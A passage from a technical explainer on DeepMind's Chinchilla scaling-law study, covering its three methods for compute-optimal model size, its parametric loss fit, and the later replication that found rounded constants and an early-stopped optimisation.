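Both exponents were 0.50. Kaplan and colleagues had also looked for the best model at each level of compute, but they trained each model on only one long schedule. In the DeepMind runs, the best model at each level was always in the last 15% of its run, as expected if a model does best near the end of its schedule.

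This also shows a weakness of the method. A run can have the lowest loss at a given level of compute only near its end, and each model size had only four runs. If the team spaced the four run lengths evenly on a logarithmic scale, each was about 2.5 times as long as the one before, so at most levels of compute many sizes had no run close to finishing. A size may have the lowest loss at such a level partly because one of its runs happened to end there.

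The paper gives a range of 0.488 to 0.502 for the model-size exponent. The team refitted 100 times, each time to a random 80% of the data, and took the 10th and 90th percentiles, so the range is narrower than a 95% interval would be. It probably also understates the uncertainty because the 1,500 points come from a much smaller number of runs, and neighbouring points often lie on the same curve.

### The IsoFLOP method

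The IsoFLOP method compares only finished runs. Hoffmann and colleagues fixed nine compute budgets: 6 × 10^18, 10^19, 3 × 10^19, 6 × 10^19, 10^20, 3 × 10^20, 6 × 10^20, 10^21 and 3 × 10^21 FLOPs. At each budget they trained models of many sizes, up to 16 billion parameters, each on the number of tokens that used up the budget. They matched the learning-rate schedule to that number. They say this method gives fewer data points than the envelope method, but that the points better represent a fully trained model.

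At a fixed budget, a plot of final loss against the logarithm of model size looks like a valley. The team fitted a parabola to each valley,

L = c₀ + c₁ log N + c₂ (log N)²,

which has its lowest point at

log N_opt = −c₁ / (2c₂).

Suppose models with 0.5, 1 and 2 billion parameters reach losses of 2.60, 2.58 and 2.60 nats at the same budget. The lowest point of the parabola is then at 1 billion parameters. If the largest model had reached 2.59 instead, the lowest point would move to 1.12 billion. A 0.01-nat error in one run therefore shifts the estimate by 12%, and having many sizes at each budget helps to limit this. Fitting a parabola can also add the bias that Czech and colleagues found.

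The nine lowest points give nine pairs of budget and best model size. A straight line through them on logarithmic axes has a slope of 0.49, which is the exponent for model size, and the exponent for tokens is 0.51. Readers can check the slope from the paper's table of results, which lists 1.20 × 10^20 FLOPs as the budget for which a billion parameters is best, and 1.32 × 10^22 for ten billion. The budget grows 110-fold while the model grows tenfold, and log 10 / log 110 = 0.49.

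The range for this exponent, 0.462 to 0.534, is much wider than the envelope method's. It includes 0.50 and lies far below Kaplan's 0.73, but it is wide enough to matter in an extrapolation. At Gopher's budget, the IsoFLOP line gives 63 billion parameters. If the line pivots around the middle of the nine budgets, the ends of the range give about 50 billion and 91 billion. The budget allows about 38 tokens per parameter for the smaller model and 12 for the larger.

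The team repeated the procedure with four budgets on each of two other datasets. The exponent was 0.50 on C4, a collection of web text, and 0.53 on code from GitHub. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that the result does not depend on the dataset as long as no text is repeated in training. Two extra datasets are limited evidence for such a broad conclusion, especially since both are parts of MassiveText, the tokenizer was the same and the paper gives no ranges for these exponents. The code result lies within the range for the main dataset. If the difference between 0.50 and 0.53 is real, the best model for code would grow 23% more than the best model for web text over a thousandfold increase in compute.

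A later study at Meta, which used different data and tokenizers, gives stronger support. In *Compute Optimal Tokenization*, Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026) trained 1,308 models with budgets from 5 × 10^18 to 2 × 10^21 FLOPs and fitted IsoFLOP parabolas. The exponent for the amount of data was 0.501 (95% interval 0.471 to 0.532) for models with ordinary tokenizers and 0.475 (0.467 to 0.483) for models that group bytes into tokens internally. The exponents for model size are therefore about 0.50 and 0.525. However, every run used the same learning rate and batch size, which may not suit all model sizes equally well.

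### Where 20 tokens per parameter comes from

Hoffmann and colleagues never state a rule of 20 tokens per parameter. Readers derived it from the tables in which the paper lists, for various model sizes, the number of tokens that would make that size the best choice. Dividing tokens by parameters gives these ratios:

| Model size | Tokens (envelope) | Tokens per parameter | Tokens (IsoFLOP) | Tokens per parameter |
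|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 8.0 billion | 20.0 | 7.7 billion | 19.3 |
| 1 billion | 20.2 billion | 20.2 | 20.0 billion | 20.0 |
| 10 billion | 205.1 billion | 20.5 | 219.5 billion | 22.0 |
| 175 billion | 3.7 trillion | 21.1 | 4.3 trillion | 24.6 |
| 1 trillion | 21.2 trillion | 21.2 | 26.5 trillion | 26.5 |
| 10 trillion | 216.2 trillion | 21.6 | 292.0 trillion | 29.2 |

The two methods agree almost exactly at a billion parameters, where the team had plenty of runs. They differ more at larger sizes because an exponent of 0.49 makes the ratio of tokens to parameters grow as C^0.02. No model in the fits had more than 16 billion parameters, so the last three rows are extrapolations. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025), a study of an alternative to the transformer, takes the Chinchilla result to be a constant ratio of about 22. In its own IsoFLOP fits, the best ratio fell as models grew.

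The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is less certain than the rule that parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate, because the same runs can yield quite a different ratio. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) refitted the points read from DeepMind's figure with both loss exponents fixed at one third. Parameters and tokens then grow at exactly the same rate, but the best ratio is 36.4 ± 2.1. At Gopher's budget, this means about 51 billion parameters, compared with 69 billion at a ratio of 20.

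The best number of tokens per parameter also depends on the tokenizer. Limisiewicz and colleagues varied the average token length from one byte to twelve and found that this number changed, while the best number of bytes stayed near 60 per parameter for English text. That is about 13 tokens with the Llama 3 tokenizer, which averages 4.57 bytes per token, and about 59 with a tokenizer that treats each character as a token. For Russian, the best ratio at a budget of 10^20 FLOPs was 96 bytes per parameter, partly because Russian needs about twice as many bytes as English to express the same content. A team with a different tokenizer should therefore reuse the ratio of bytes to parameters, and a team working in another language should measure its own.

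Many researchers use 20 tokens per parameter as a convention. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) uses it to define its standard amount of training, but warns that the ratio came from a different model family, optimizer, tokenizer and mixture of data. Developers have trained with far more tokens per parameter to get models that are cheaper to run. In *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026), Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues checked the published figures for 257 models. Excluding mixture-of-experts models, the median was 1,040 tokens per parameter for models with 1 to 10 billion parameters and 210 for those with 10 to 100 billion.

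### A direct test at 10^21 FLOPs

Hoffmann and colleagues compared their allocation with Kaplan's by training one model of each recommended size on a budget of 10^21 FLOPs. Their envelope method gave 2.86 billion parameters, and they calculated 4.68 billion from Kaplan's paper. The 4.68 billion figure matches Kaplan's measured rule if only half the budget counts as C_min, as it does for training at the critical batch size. The rule would give 7.8 billion if the whole budget counted, so they chose the reading of Kaplan that was closer to their own result.

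The Chinchilla study trained models with 2.80 and 4.74 billion parameters, using the same batch size, peak learning rate and ratio of depth to width. By the 6ND formula, the smaller model was trained on about 60 billion tokens (21 per parameter) and the larger one on about 35 billion (7 per parameter). The smaller model had the lower loss at the end of training.

Little besides model size and training length could explain the outcome of this comparison. But the test involved no extrapolation, because 10^21 FLOPs is one of the nine budgets in the IsoFLOP experiment. It shows that 2.8 billion parameters is a better choice than 4.7 billion at that budget, but a test at a single budget can't show how the best size grows with compute.

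### Chinchilla against Gopher

The larger test used roughly Gopher's compute budget, far more than any of the scaling runs. For that budget, the three methods put the best size between 40 and 70 billion parameters. The team chose 70 billion, citing the dataset and computational efficiency. A model with 40 billion parameters would have needed about 2.4 trillion tokens to use the same compute, slightly more than all of MassiveText. Even with 1.4 trillion tokens, training Chinchilla took 1.24 passes through the main web collection and 3.4 through Wikipedia.

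| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 1.1 | 20 |
| Layers and width | 80 and 16,384 | 80 and 8,192 |
| Optimizer | Adam | AdamW |
| Precision of stored parameters | 16 bits | 32 bits |
| Peak learning rate | 4 × 10^−5 | 1 × 10^−4 |
| Batch size in tokens | 3 million, later 6 million | 1.5 million, later 3 million |

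Chinchilla did better than Gopher on almost all the tasks. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, it answered 67.6% of questions correctly, against Gopher's 60.0%. It scored higher in 51 subjects, the same in two and lower in four. On 62 tasks from BIG-bench, a broad collection of language tasks, it averaged 65.1% against Gopher's 54.4% and scored lower on only four. The gap was smaller on some tests of common sense. Chinchilla scored 80.8% on HellaSwag against Gopher's 79.2%, and both scored 81.8% on PIQA.

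Chinchilla also predicted text better in every part of the Pile, a public collection of texts for evaluating language models. Hoffmann and colleagues gave this result less weight because the test passages are more likely to appear in a training set over four times as large.

Some of Chinchilla's advantage over Gopher came from changes other than size and data. Gopher stored its parameters as 16-bit numbers and rounded them randomly after each update, which Rae and colleagues later found reduced performance somewhat. Chinchilla was trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam with a different form of weight decay, which gave better results than Adam in DeepMind's tests at 417 million and 1.4 billion parameters. A 680-million-parameter model trained with the Chinchilla setup did clearly better than one trained with the Gopher setup. The team did not train a 280-billion-parameter model with the new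 setup or a 70-billion-parameter model with the old one, so nobody can tell how much of the 7.6-point gain on MMLU came from each cause.

Still, the evidence that Gopher was too large is strong. A model a quarter of its size beat it on nearly every task, and in the test at 10^21 FLOPs, the smaller of the two models did better with the same optimizer.

The comparison is much weaker evidence about the allocation exponent. Starting from 2.86 billion parameters at 10^21 FLOPs, an exponent of 0.50 gives about 69 billion at Gopher's budget, and an exponent of 0.72 gives 280 billion. A bound on the exponent follows if we assume that the loss rises equally fast on both sides of the best size, on a logarithmic scale, and ignore the change of optimizer. If 70 billion parameters beats 280 billion, the best size must then be below 140 billion, the midpoint on that scale, and the exponent must be below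 0.61. Exponents of 0.46, 0.50 and 0.58 are all consistent with the result.

To narrow down the best size, the team would have needed to train several models between and below these two sizes, all with the same setup. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that they had only two comparable runs at large scale and none at intermediate scales. They trained Chinchilla only once because of the cost. They also saw signs that the best size grows more slowly at high compute than a power law implies. If so, even 70 billion parameters may have been too many.

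## How the Chinchilla study fitted its parametric loss formula

The envelope and IsoFLOP methods find the best model size for a budget, but they don't give a formula for the loss of any other model. To get one, Hoffmann and colleagues took the final losses of all the runs from both experiments and fitted

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

The formula has five unknown constants: E, A, B, α and β. E is the irreducible loss, A/N^α is the extra loss from limited model size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited training. Because the terms are added, a given increase in model size lowers the loss by the same amount however long the training. With the constants the team found, going from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters lowers the loss by 0.195 nats, whether both models get 20 billion tokens or 2 trillion.

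### Splitting the loss into three parts

The paper's appendix derives the formula by comparing three predictors, each of which assigns probabilities to the next token:

- f*, the best possible predictor of any kind
- f_N, the best predictor that a transformer with N parameters can represent
- f̄, the model that training actually produces after one pass through D tokens

If L(f) is the expected loss of predictor f on the whole distribution of text, then

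L(f̄) = L(f*) + [L(f_N) − L(f*)] + [L(f̄) − L(f_N)].

This equation always holds, because L(f*) and L(f_N) cancel. Neither bracket can be negative, since f* has the lowest loss of all functions and f_N has the lowest loss of all transformers of its size. It is also a theorem that L(f*) equals the entropy of the next token given the text before it, which is a measure of how unpredictable the text is. (The appendix leaves out the minus sign in its definition of the loss, but the argument needs it.)

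The paper loosely calls L(f*) the entropy of natural text. The value of L(f*) depends on the mixture of text, the tokenizer and how much preceding text the predictor receives.

The derivation so far is exact, but it only splits the loss into a constant, a model-size gap that depends on N and a training gap that may depend on both N and D. To reach the formula, the team had to assume that the model-size gap is a power law in N and that the training gap is a power law in D alone.

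### How far theory supports the power laws

Hoffmann and colleagues expected the model-size gap to be proportional to 1/N^0.5, at least for networks with two layers. They cited *Approximation Rates for Neural Networks with General Activation Functions* (Siegel and Xu, 2019), which proved that a network with one hidden layer of n neurons can approximate certain functions with an error of at most a constant times 1/n^0.5. The functions must have a bounded Barron norm, which limits the size of their rapid oscillations.

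This is weak support for a law about transformers. A transformer is a different kind of network, and nobody has shown that the ideal predictor of text has a bounded Barron norm. The theorem also gives only an upper limit on the error, which could fall faster, and it measures error as the distance between two functions instead of as cross-entropy. When a predictor is close to the true probabilities, its excess cross-entropy is roughly proportional to the square of its error, so an error that shrinks as n^−0.5 would suggest an excess cross-entropy that shrinks as 1/n.

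The training gap combines two errors that Bottou and Bousquet treat separately in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*. Estimation error arises because a finite sample differs from the distribution it came from, and optimisation error arises because training stops before it finds the best fit to the sample. In a single pass through the data, every batch is new, so each training step lowers, on average, the expected loss on the whole distribution. Hoffmann and colleagues could therefore treat the two errors as one, which depends on how fast stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the basic method of training on random batches, approaches the lowest expected loss the model can reach.

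Hoffmann and colleagues expected the error to fall no faster than 1/D^0.5 as the amount of training data, D, grows. They relied on results like those in Bubeck's *Convex Optimization* (2014). For smooth convex functions, which have no local minima worse than the global one, the error of SGD after t examples is at most a constant divided by √t, plus a term that shrinks faster. But a neural network's loss is not a convex function of its parameters. Even among convex functions the rate varies, and *Convex Optimization* gives a rate of 1/t for those that curve upward by at least a fixed amount everywhere.

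The assumption that the training gap doesn't depend on N comes from the same results. The bound for SGD doesn't include the number of parameters, but it does include the size of the gradients and of the region being searched, and both could change as a model grows. In Bottou and Bousquet's simplest bound, the estimation error is proportional to √(d/n) for d parameters and n examples, so it gets worse when a larger model trains on the same data. Theory therefore leaves open whether the last term should depend on N.

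The fitted exponents, 0.34 for model size and 0.28 for tokens, are both well below one half. Hoffmann and colleagues found this unsurprising for tokens, because they took one half to be a limit, and they suggested designing better models and training methods to raise both exponents. But no theorem they cited predicts either value. The decomposition suggests the formula's general form, and everything else, including the exponents, has to come from the fit.

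### Turning the formula into a fitting problem

To find the five constants, the team minimised

Σ Huber_δ( LSE(e, a − α log N, b − β log D) − log L ),

where the sum runs over all training runs, L is the measured loss, and the logarithms are natural. The letters e, a and b stand for log E, log A and log B. The paper also uses a and b for the allocation exponents, which are different quantities.

The fitting procedure first compares the logarithms of the predicted and measured losses, which makes the errors proportional. An error of 0.02 nats is 1% of a loss of 2 nats but only 0.4% of a loss of 5 nats, so taking logarithms gives the better models somewhat more weight. Logarithms would suit random errors that grew in proportion to the loss, but Czech and colleagues found no strong evidence in six IsoFLOP experiments that the errors varied with the compute budget. When they fitted 217 runs from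 the Chinchilla study with and without logarithms, the allocation exponent changed by only 0.01.

The log-sum-exp function, LSE, takes the exponential of each of its arguments, adds the results and takes the logarithm of the sum:

LSE(x, y, z) = log(exp(x) + exp(y) + exp(z)).

Since exp(a − α log N) equals A/N^α, the LSE in the objective is log(E + A/N^α + B/D^β). The LSE form lets the program search over any values of log E, log A and log B while keeping E, A and B positive. It also lets the program subtract the largest argument before taking exponentials and add it back at the end. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026), which uses the same recipe for models of molecules, points out that this avoids numbers too large or too small for the computer to store.

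### The Huber loss

The Huber loss sets the penalty for each run. If r is the difference between the predicted and measured log losses, the penalty is

- r²/2 if |r| is at most δ
- δ × (|r| − δ/2) if |r| is larger.

Small errors thus count by their square and large errors roughly in proportion to their size. With the team's δ of 0.001, a run that is off by 0.1 in log loss (about 10%) adds about 10 times as much to the total as a run that is off by 0.01. With squared errors it would add 100 times as much, and a few failed runs could distort the whole curve. Under the Huber loss, such runs still affect the fit, but their influence stops growing once the error exceeds δ. *Theoretical Foundations of Scaling Law in Familial Models* (2025) therefore goes too far in describing the loss as effectively ignoring them.

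A δ of 0.001 corresponds to an error of only 0.0025 nats in a loss of 2.5 nats, while Czech and colleagues chose noise levels of 0.01 to 0.05 nats to match what they saw in real IsoFLOP experiments. Most runs therefore probably fall outside the squared region, and the fit comes close to minimising the sum of absolute errors. The squared region still helps because it removes the sharp corner at zero error, which would cause trouble for a gradient-based optimiser.

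Hoffmann and colleagues chose δ by how well the fit predicted held-out larger runs. With a larger δ, the formula overfit the low-compute runs and predicted the held-out runs poorly. This is as expected, because the small runs had the largest errors, and a larger δ widens the range of errors that are squared, which gives large errors more influence on the fit. Lowering δ below 0.001 did not affect the predictions, as one would expect if the fit was already close to minimising absolute errors. The paper gives no figures for these comparisons.

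A good way to choose a setting like δ is to check how well the fit predicts larger held-out runs, because the fit is meant for extrapolation. The study of molecular models instead compared values of δ from 10^−2 to 10^−6 by R², a measure of fit based on squared errors. R² favours fits that bend toward outliers, which the Huber loss is meant to prevent. The study also dropped its runs on the two smallest amounts of data, because training had ended before the loss levelled off and including those runs made the fit unstable.

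### The search for the best constants

The team minimised the objective with L-BFGS, a standard algorithm that starts from one set of constants and improves it step by step. At each step it calculates the slope of the objective and estimates the curvature from how the slope changed over the last few steps. This usually takes far fewer steps than following the slope alone. But L-BFGS only finds a local minimum, a point that no small change can improve, and this objective can have several, so the result may depend on the starting point.

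To reduce that risk, the team ran L-BFGS from every combination of these values and kept the result with the lowest objective:

| Constant | Starting values | Number of values |
|---|---|---|
| α | 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 | 5 |
| β | 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 | 5 |
| log E | −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5, 1 | 5 |
| log A | 0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 | 6 |
| log B | 0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 | 6 |

The grid has 5 × 5 × 5 × 6 × 6 = 4,500 starting points, with E ranging from 0.37 to 2.7 nats and A and B each ranging from 1 to 72 billion. Hoffmann and colleagues report that the best starting point was not at the edge of the grid, which is some evidence that the range was wide enough.

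In simulations by Czech and colleagues, these precautions reduced the largest errors. They generated noisy data from a known formula with very unequal exponents, then fitted the data 9,216 times with each of several methods. Fits that started from a single random point and did not use the log-sum-exp form had errors of up to 296% in the allocation exponent. The largest error with the Chinchilla method was 44%.

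A grid of starting points still can't guarantee the best fit. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, call its range and spacing entirely heuristic. They developed an algorithm that can prove how close a fit is to the lowest possible objective, and applied it to four sets of published training runs. Fits from a grid of 3,125 starting points had objectives 2% to 180% above the minimum. For the Llama 3 runs, a grid of 32 gave a better fit than the grid of 3,125.

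The fit is difficult partly because very different constants can give nearly the same predictions. If α rises by 0.01 and A rises by 23% to compensate, the model-size term is unchanged at a billion parameters. It rises by 0.024 nats at 70 million parameters and falls by 0.004 nats at 16 billion, the two ends of the Chinchilla study's range. The objective is therefore nearly flat along some directions and steep along others. In one of Czech and colleagues' examples, which fitted A and B directly instead of their logarithms, the curvature in the steepest direction was about 3.5 × 10^11 times that in the flattest. An optimizer can make good progress in the steep directions and meet its stopping rule before it has settled the flat ones.

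### The published constants

The paper prints E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found more precise values in comments that the team had left in the paper's source file:

| E | A | B | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6934 | 406.4 | 410.7 | 0.3392 | 0.2849 |

E is close to the 1.7 nats that Kaplan and colleagues tentatively suggested for the irreducible loss. The two studies used different text and tokenizers, so the agreement means little.

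### The best allocation in closed form

Once the constants are known, the best allocation follows from a short calculation. With C = 6ND, the number of tokens is D = C/(6N), so the loss at a fixed budget depends only on N:

L = E + A/N^α + B × (6N/C)^β.

As N grows, the second term falls and the third rises. At the minimum the derivative is zero, which gives

αA/N^α = βB/D^β.

Replacing D with C/(6N) again and solving for N gives

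N_opt = G × (C/6)^a and D_opt = (1/G) × (C/6)^b,

where

G = (αA / βB)^(1/(α+β)), a = β/(α+β), b = α/(α+β).

The allocation exponents depend only on the ratio between α and β. If α and β are equal, model size and tokens grow at the same rate, whether both are 0.3 or 0.5. If β is smaller than α, tokens must grow faster than model size. A and B affect only the multiplier G, and E does not affect the allocation.

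When the loss is minimized for a given compute budget, limited model size accounts for a share β/(α+β) of the loss above E. This share equals a, so it is the same at every budget, about 46% with the unrounded constants. The minimum loss above E is proportional to C^(−αβ/(α+β)), or C^−0.155, so ten times the compute reduces it by 30%.

### The answer for Gopher's budget

With 5.76 × 10^23 FLOPs, the calculation runs as follows:

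1. C/6 = 9.6 × 10^22.
2. a = 0.2849 / (0.3392 + 0.2849) = 0.4565.
3. αA = 137.9 and βB = 117.0, so G = (137.9/117.0)^(1/0.6241) = 1.30.
4. N_opt = 1.30 × (9.6 × 10^22)^0.4565 = 4.03 × 10^10, or about 40 billion parameters.
5. D_opt = 9.6 × 10^22 / (4.03 × 10^10) = 2.38 × 10^12, or about 2.4 trillion tokens.

This is about 59 tokens per parameter. With the rounded exponents printed in the paper instead of the more precise ones, the same steps give 32 billion parameters and 3.0 trillion tokens, or 93 tokens per parameter.

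The formula also predicts the loss for other ways of spending the same budget:

| Model size | Training tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited training | Total, including E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 280 billion | 343 billion | 0.053 | 0.212 | 1.959 |
| 70 billion | 1.37 trillion | 0.085 | 0.143 | 1.922 |
| 40 billion | 2.38 trillion | 0.103 | 0.122 | 1.918 |

By this formula, the 280-billion-parameter model has a loss about 0.04 nats higher than the best model, and about 80% of its loss above E comes from limited training. The losses at 70 billion and 40 billion parameters differ by less than 0.004 nats, so training Chinchilla at 70 billion raised its loss very little even if the formula was right.

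### Disagreement with the other two methods

The three methods give the following recommendations for Gopher's compute budget. The exponent ranges again run from the 10th to the 90th percentile of the refits.

| Method | Allocation exponent a | Best model size | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Envelope | 0.50 (0.488 to 0.502) | 67 billion | 1.5 trillion | 22 |
| IsoFLOP | 0.49 (0.462 to 0.534) | 63 billion | 1.5 trillion | 24 |
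| Parametric fit | 0.46 (0.454 to 0.455) | 40 billion | 2.4 trillion | 59 |

Under the parametric fit, the best ratio of tokens to parameters grows with compute C as C^0.087. The ratio is 34 at 10^21 FLOPs, 59 at Gopher's budget and 76 at 10^25 FLOPs. It equals 20 only at about 2 × 10^18 FLOPs, which is less than the smallest budget in the IsoFLOP experiment. The formula therefore conflicts with the rule of 20 tokens per parameter at nearly every budget of interest.

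The range for the parametric fit, 0.454 to 0.455, should have raised suspicion because it is 14 times narrower than the envelope method's range and 72 times narrower than the IsoFLOP method's. The parametric fit combined the runs from both experiments, which should narrow its range somewhat, but hardly by that much. If correct, the range also excludes every value in the other two.

The paper's own numbers do not agree to that precision either. The unrounded constants give a = 0.4565, just outside the reported range of 0.454 to 0.455. The range for b is 0.542 to 0.543, but a and b must sum to one, so b should lie between 0.545 and 0.546. In the paper's table of the best compute budget for each model size under this method, the slope between the entries for 1 billion and 10 trillion parameters is 0.459. The same table lists 1.26 × 10^24 FLOPs for 175 billion parameters, but the tokens in that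 row imply 1.26 × 10^25.

Hoffmann and colleagues noticed that the parametric fit favoured smaller models, and they argued that this was because it gave more weight to the large runs. Runs with up to 10^21 FLOPs had larger errors than the rest, so the Huber loss treated them as outliers. The team also fitted separate lines to the first, middle and last third of the points on the envelope. The slopes differed, and they concluded that the best model size grows more slowly at high compute than at low compute. A fit dominated by the large runs would therefore have a lower exponent.

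This explanation fits the direction of the disagreement, but it has weaknesses. The Huber loss limits a poorly fitted run's influence without removing it. With δ at 0.001, most of the large runs probably reach the same limit, so the small runs should have kept nearly as much influence per run as the large ones. The explanation also depends on curvature that the formula cannot represent, because the formula's best model size is an exact power law in compute. And if the small and large runs favoured different exponents, refits to random subsets should have varied more as the mix of runs changed, but they hardly varied. The main cause was that the search stopped before reaching the minimum, as Besiroglu and colleagues report.

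## What checks of the published Chinchilla coefficients found

The early stop was discovered because the published formula did not fit the runs it was meant to describe. In 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI tried to repeat the parametric fit. They did not have DeepMind's data, so they first recovered it from a figure. Two later papers checked other parts of the work, one by extracting data points from a different plot and the other by recounting the models' parameters.

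### Recovering the runs from a figure

The figure is a scatter plot with one dot per training run. A dot's position shows the run's compute and model size, and its colour shows the final loss. The paper's PDF stores the plot as drawing instructions instead of pixels, so the team could convert it to SVG, a text format for graphics, and read every dot's position and colour with a script. They then calculated the number of training tokens from compute and model size, using C ≈ 6ND. They recovered data for 245 of the more than 400 runs in the study.

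The positions are nearly exact, but the axis for model size has labels and no tick marks, so the team assumed that the vertical middle of each label marked its value. The colours are less precise. The colour bar covers losses from 2 to 5 nats in 256 steps on a logarithmic scale, so neighbouring colours differ by about 0.4% of the loss, or roughly 0.01 nats for most models. An error of that size can't explain a misfit of several hundredths of a nat, but it does affect the fit slightly. Rounding to the nearest colour can change a log loss by 0.0018, which is more than the Huber threshold δ of 0.001, so even a run that matched the formula exactly could fall outside the range where the Huber loss is quadratic.

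Five of the larger models trained with about 10^19 FLOPs had losses up to 70% higher than other models with similar compute. All five had fewer than 0.4 training tokens per parameter, which at this compute means more than 2 billion parameters trained on less than about 0.8 billion tokens. The team could not explain the high losses and dropped the five runs, which left 240.

### The refit

Besiroglu and colleagues minimised the same objective as Hoffmann and colleagues, with the same δ and the same grid of starting points. They measured the uncertainty with a bootstrap, fitting the formula to 4,000 samples, each of 240 runs drawn at random with replacement from the original 240. Each constant's standard error is the standard deviation of its 4,000 estimates.

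| Constant | Published (unrounded) | Refit | Standard error of the refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 | about 0.03 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 | 124.58 |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 | 1293.23 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 | 0.02 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 | 0.02 |
| a = β/(α+β) | 0.4565 | 0.513 | 0.018 |

The standard error for E is calculated from the team's p-value of 1.5 × 10^−6 for the difference in E.

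The standard error for B is 62% of the estimate and mostly reflects the uncertainty in β. B is the loss from limited data for a model trained on a single token, billions of times fewer than in any run fitted. If β rises by its standard error of 0.02, B has to rise by 61% to keep the data term unchanged at 20 billion tokens. That increase, about 1,270, is almost exactly B's standard error. Using these uncertainties therefore requires the correlations between the constants as well as their separate errors.

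Only E and β differ significantly from the published values when each constant is tested separately. The team's joint test of all five constants, which accounts for the correlations between their estimates, rejects the published values with a p-value below 10^−60.

The refit has a higher floor than the original formula and a data term that falls faster. These changes cancel in the middle of the data, so the unrounded original and the refit both predict a loss of 2.53 nats for a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens. For a model of Chinchilla's size trained with Gopher's compute budget, the original predicts 1.92 nats and the refit 1.97. The error was easy to miss because a formula can predict the loss of a typical run correctly even when its exponents are wrong.

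### Rounded exponents

The published formula had two separate faults, and the simpler one is rounding. The paper gives β as 0.28, but the value in its source file is 0.2849. The formula raises the number of training tokens, D, to this power, so the rounding multiplies the data term by D^0.0049. Because D is very large, this makes the term 12% too large at 10 billion tokens, 13% at 100 billion and 15% at Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion.

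The printed constants give 2.58 nats instead of 2.53 for the model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens. Besiroglu and colleagues had only the printed constants for the first version of their analysis, and found a mean error of 0.05 against the recovered losses. Rounding alone could explain an error of this size. In the revised version, they attribute most of the poor fit to rounding but report that the unrounded constants still fit significantly worse than their own.

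DeepMind's own recommendation for Gopher's compute budget matches the unrounded constants, so rounding did not affect it. Readers who copied the published formula got inaccurate results because its constants were rounded.

Printing four decimals would have prevented this, because an error of 0.00005 in the exponent changes the data term by only about 0.1% at a trillion tokens. Another remedy is to measure D in units that suit the data. With the unrounded constants, the data term is about 0.48 nats at 20 billion tokens, so it can also take the form

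0.48 × (D / 20 billion)^−0.2849.

Rounding the exponent to 0.28 in this version changes nothing at 20 billion tokens and only 2% at 1.4 trillion. The multiplier also has a plain meaning, unlike B.

### A search that stopped too early

The second fault was in the fit. Hoffmann and colleagues averaged the Huber penalties over the runs instead of summing them, and their optimiser stopped before it reached the minimum. Sebastian Borgeaud, one of the paper's lead authors, confirmed this in 2024 after the replication appeared.

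Averaging the objective over 400 runs, rather than summing it, leaves its minimum in the same place but makes a numerical search stop much sooner. The search usually stops when the objective's slope, or its latest improvement, falls below a fixed tolerance, and averaging makes both 400 times smaller.

The small δ makes matters worse. With δ at 0.001, a run that misses by 1% adds only about 0.00001 to the sum, so if the typical error is about 1%, the average penalty is also about 0.00001. By default, L-BFGS-B in SciPy, a widely used Python library, ends the search when no slope exceeds 0.00001 or when a step improves the objective by less than about 2 × 10^−9. Those defaults suit larger objectives. On one this small, the search can stop far from the minimum along a nearly flat direction, such as the one in which B and β change together.

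One member of the replication team later reported that making the same mistake with the recovered points reproduces the published constants. This supports both the diagnosis and the recovered data, since badly inaccurate points would be unlikely to produce the same constants.

An easy test for this fault is to restart the search from where it ended, with the objective multiplied by 1,000 or the tolerances tightened by the same factor. If the constants move, the first search had not finished. The grid of 4,500 starting points did not prevent the fault, because using many starting points guards against settling in the wrong local minimum but does not keep a search from stopping before it reaches the right one.

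### Gopher's budget again

With the refit's constants, the calculation for 5.76 × 10^23 FLOPs runs as follows:

1. C/6 = 9.6 × 10^22.
2. a = 0.3658 / (0.3478 + 0.3658) = 0.5126.
3. αA = 167.6 and βB = 762.9, so G = (167.6/762.9)^(1/0.7136) = 0.120.
4. N_opt = 0.120 × (9.6 × 10^22)^0.5126 = 7.2 × 10^10, or about 72 billion parameters.
5. D_opt = 9.6 × 10^22 / (7.2 × 10^10) = 1.3 × 10^12, or about 1.3 trillion tokens.

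The result is very close to the model that DeepMind trained. Comparing it with the published constants separates the effects of the two faults:

| Constants | Best model size | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed in the paper | 32 billion | 3.0 trillion | 93 |
| Unrounded | 40 billion | 2.4 trillion | 59 |
| Refit | 72 billion | 1.3 trillion | 18 |

Rounding the coefficients reduces the estimated compute-optimal model size by 20%, and stopping the fit early reduces it by a further 44%. The effect of the early stop grows with the compute budget because stopping early changed the allocation exponent. At 10^26 FLOPs, the optimal model has 420 billion parameters under the unrounded constants and about 1 trillion under the refit.

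The refit agrees with the envelope and IsoFLOP methods, which gave 67 billion and 63 billion parameters for Gopher's compute budget. Besiroglu and colleagues count this agreement as further evidence for their constants. It is good evidence that they repaired the analysis, but weaker evidence that the shared answer is right, because all three methods use overlapping sets of runs from one laboratory, and a flaw in those runs would affect them all.

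Many other calculations had used the faulty constants by the time they were corrected, and Besiroglu and colleagues list several. Sardana and colleagues used them to weigh the cost of training a model against the cost of running it, and Faiz and colleagues used them to relate a model's loss to the carbon emissions from training it. The blog post "chinchilla's wild implications" used them to argue that developers might run out of text. Epoch AI's own researchers also used them to estimate an upper bound on the compute needed to train models that could replace human researchers.

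### An interval fifty times too narrow

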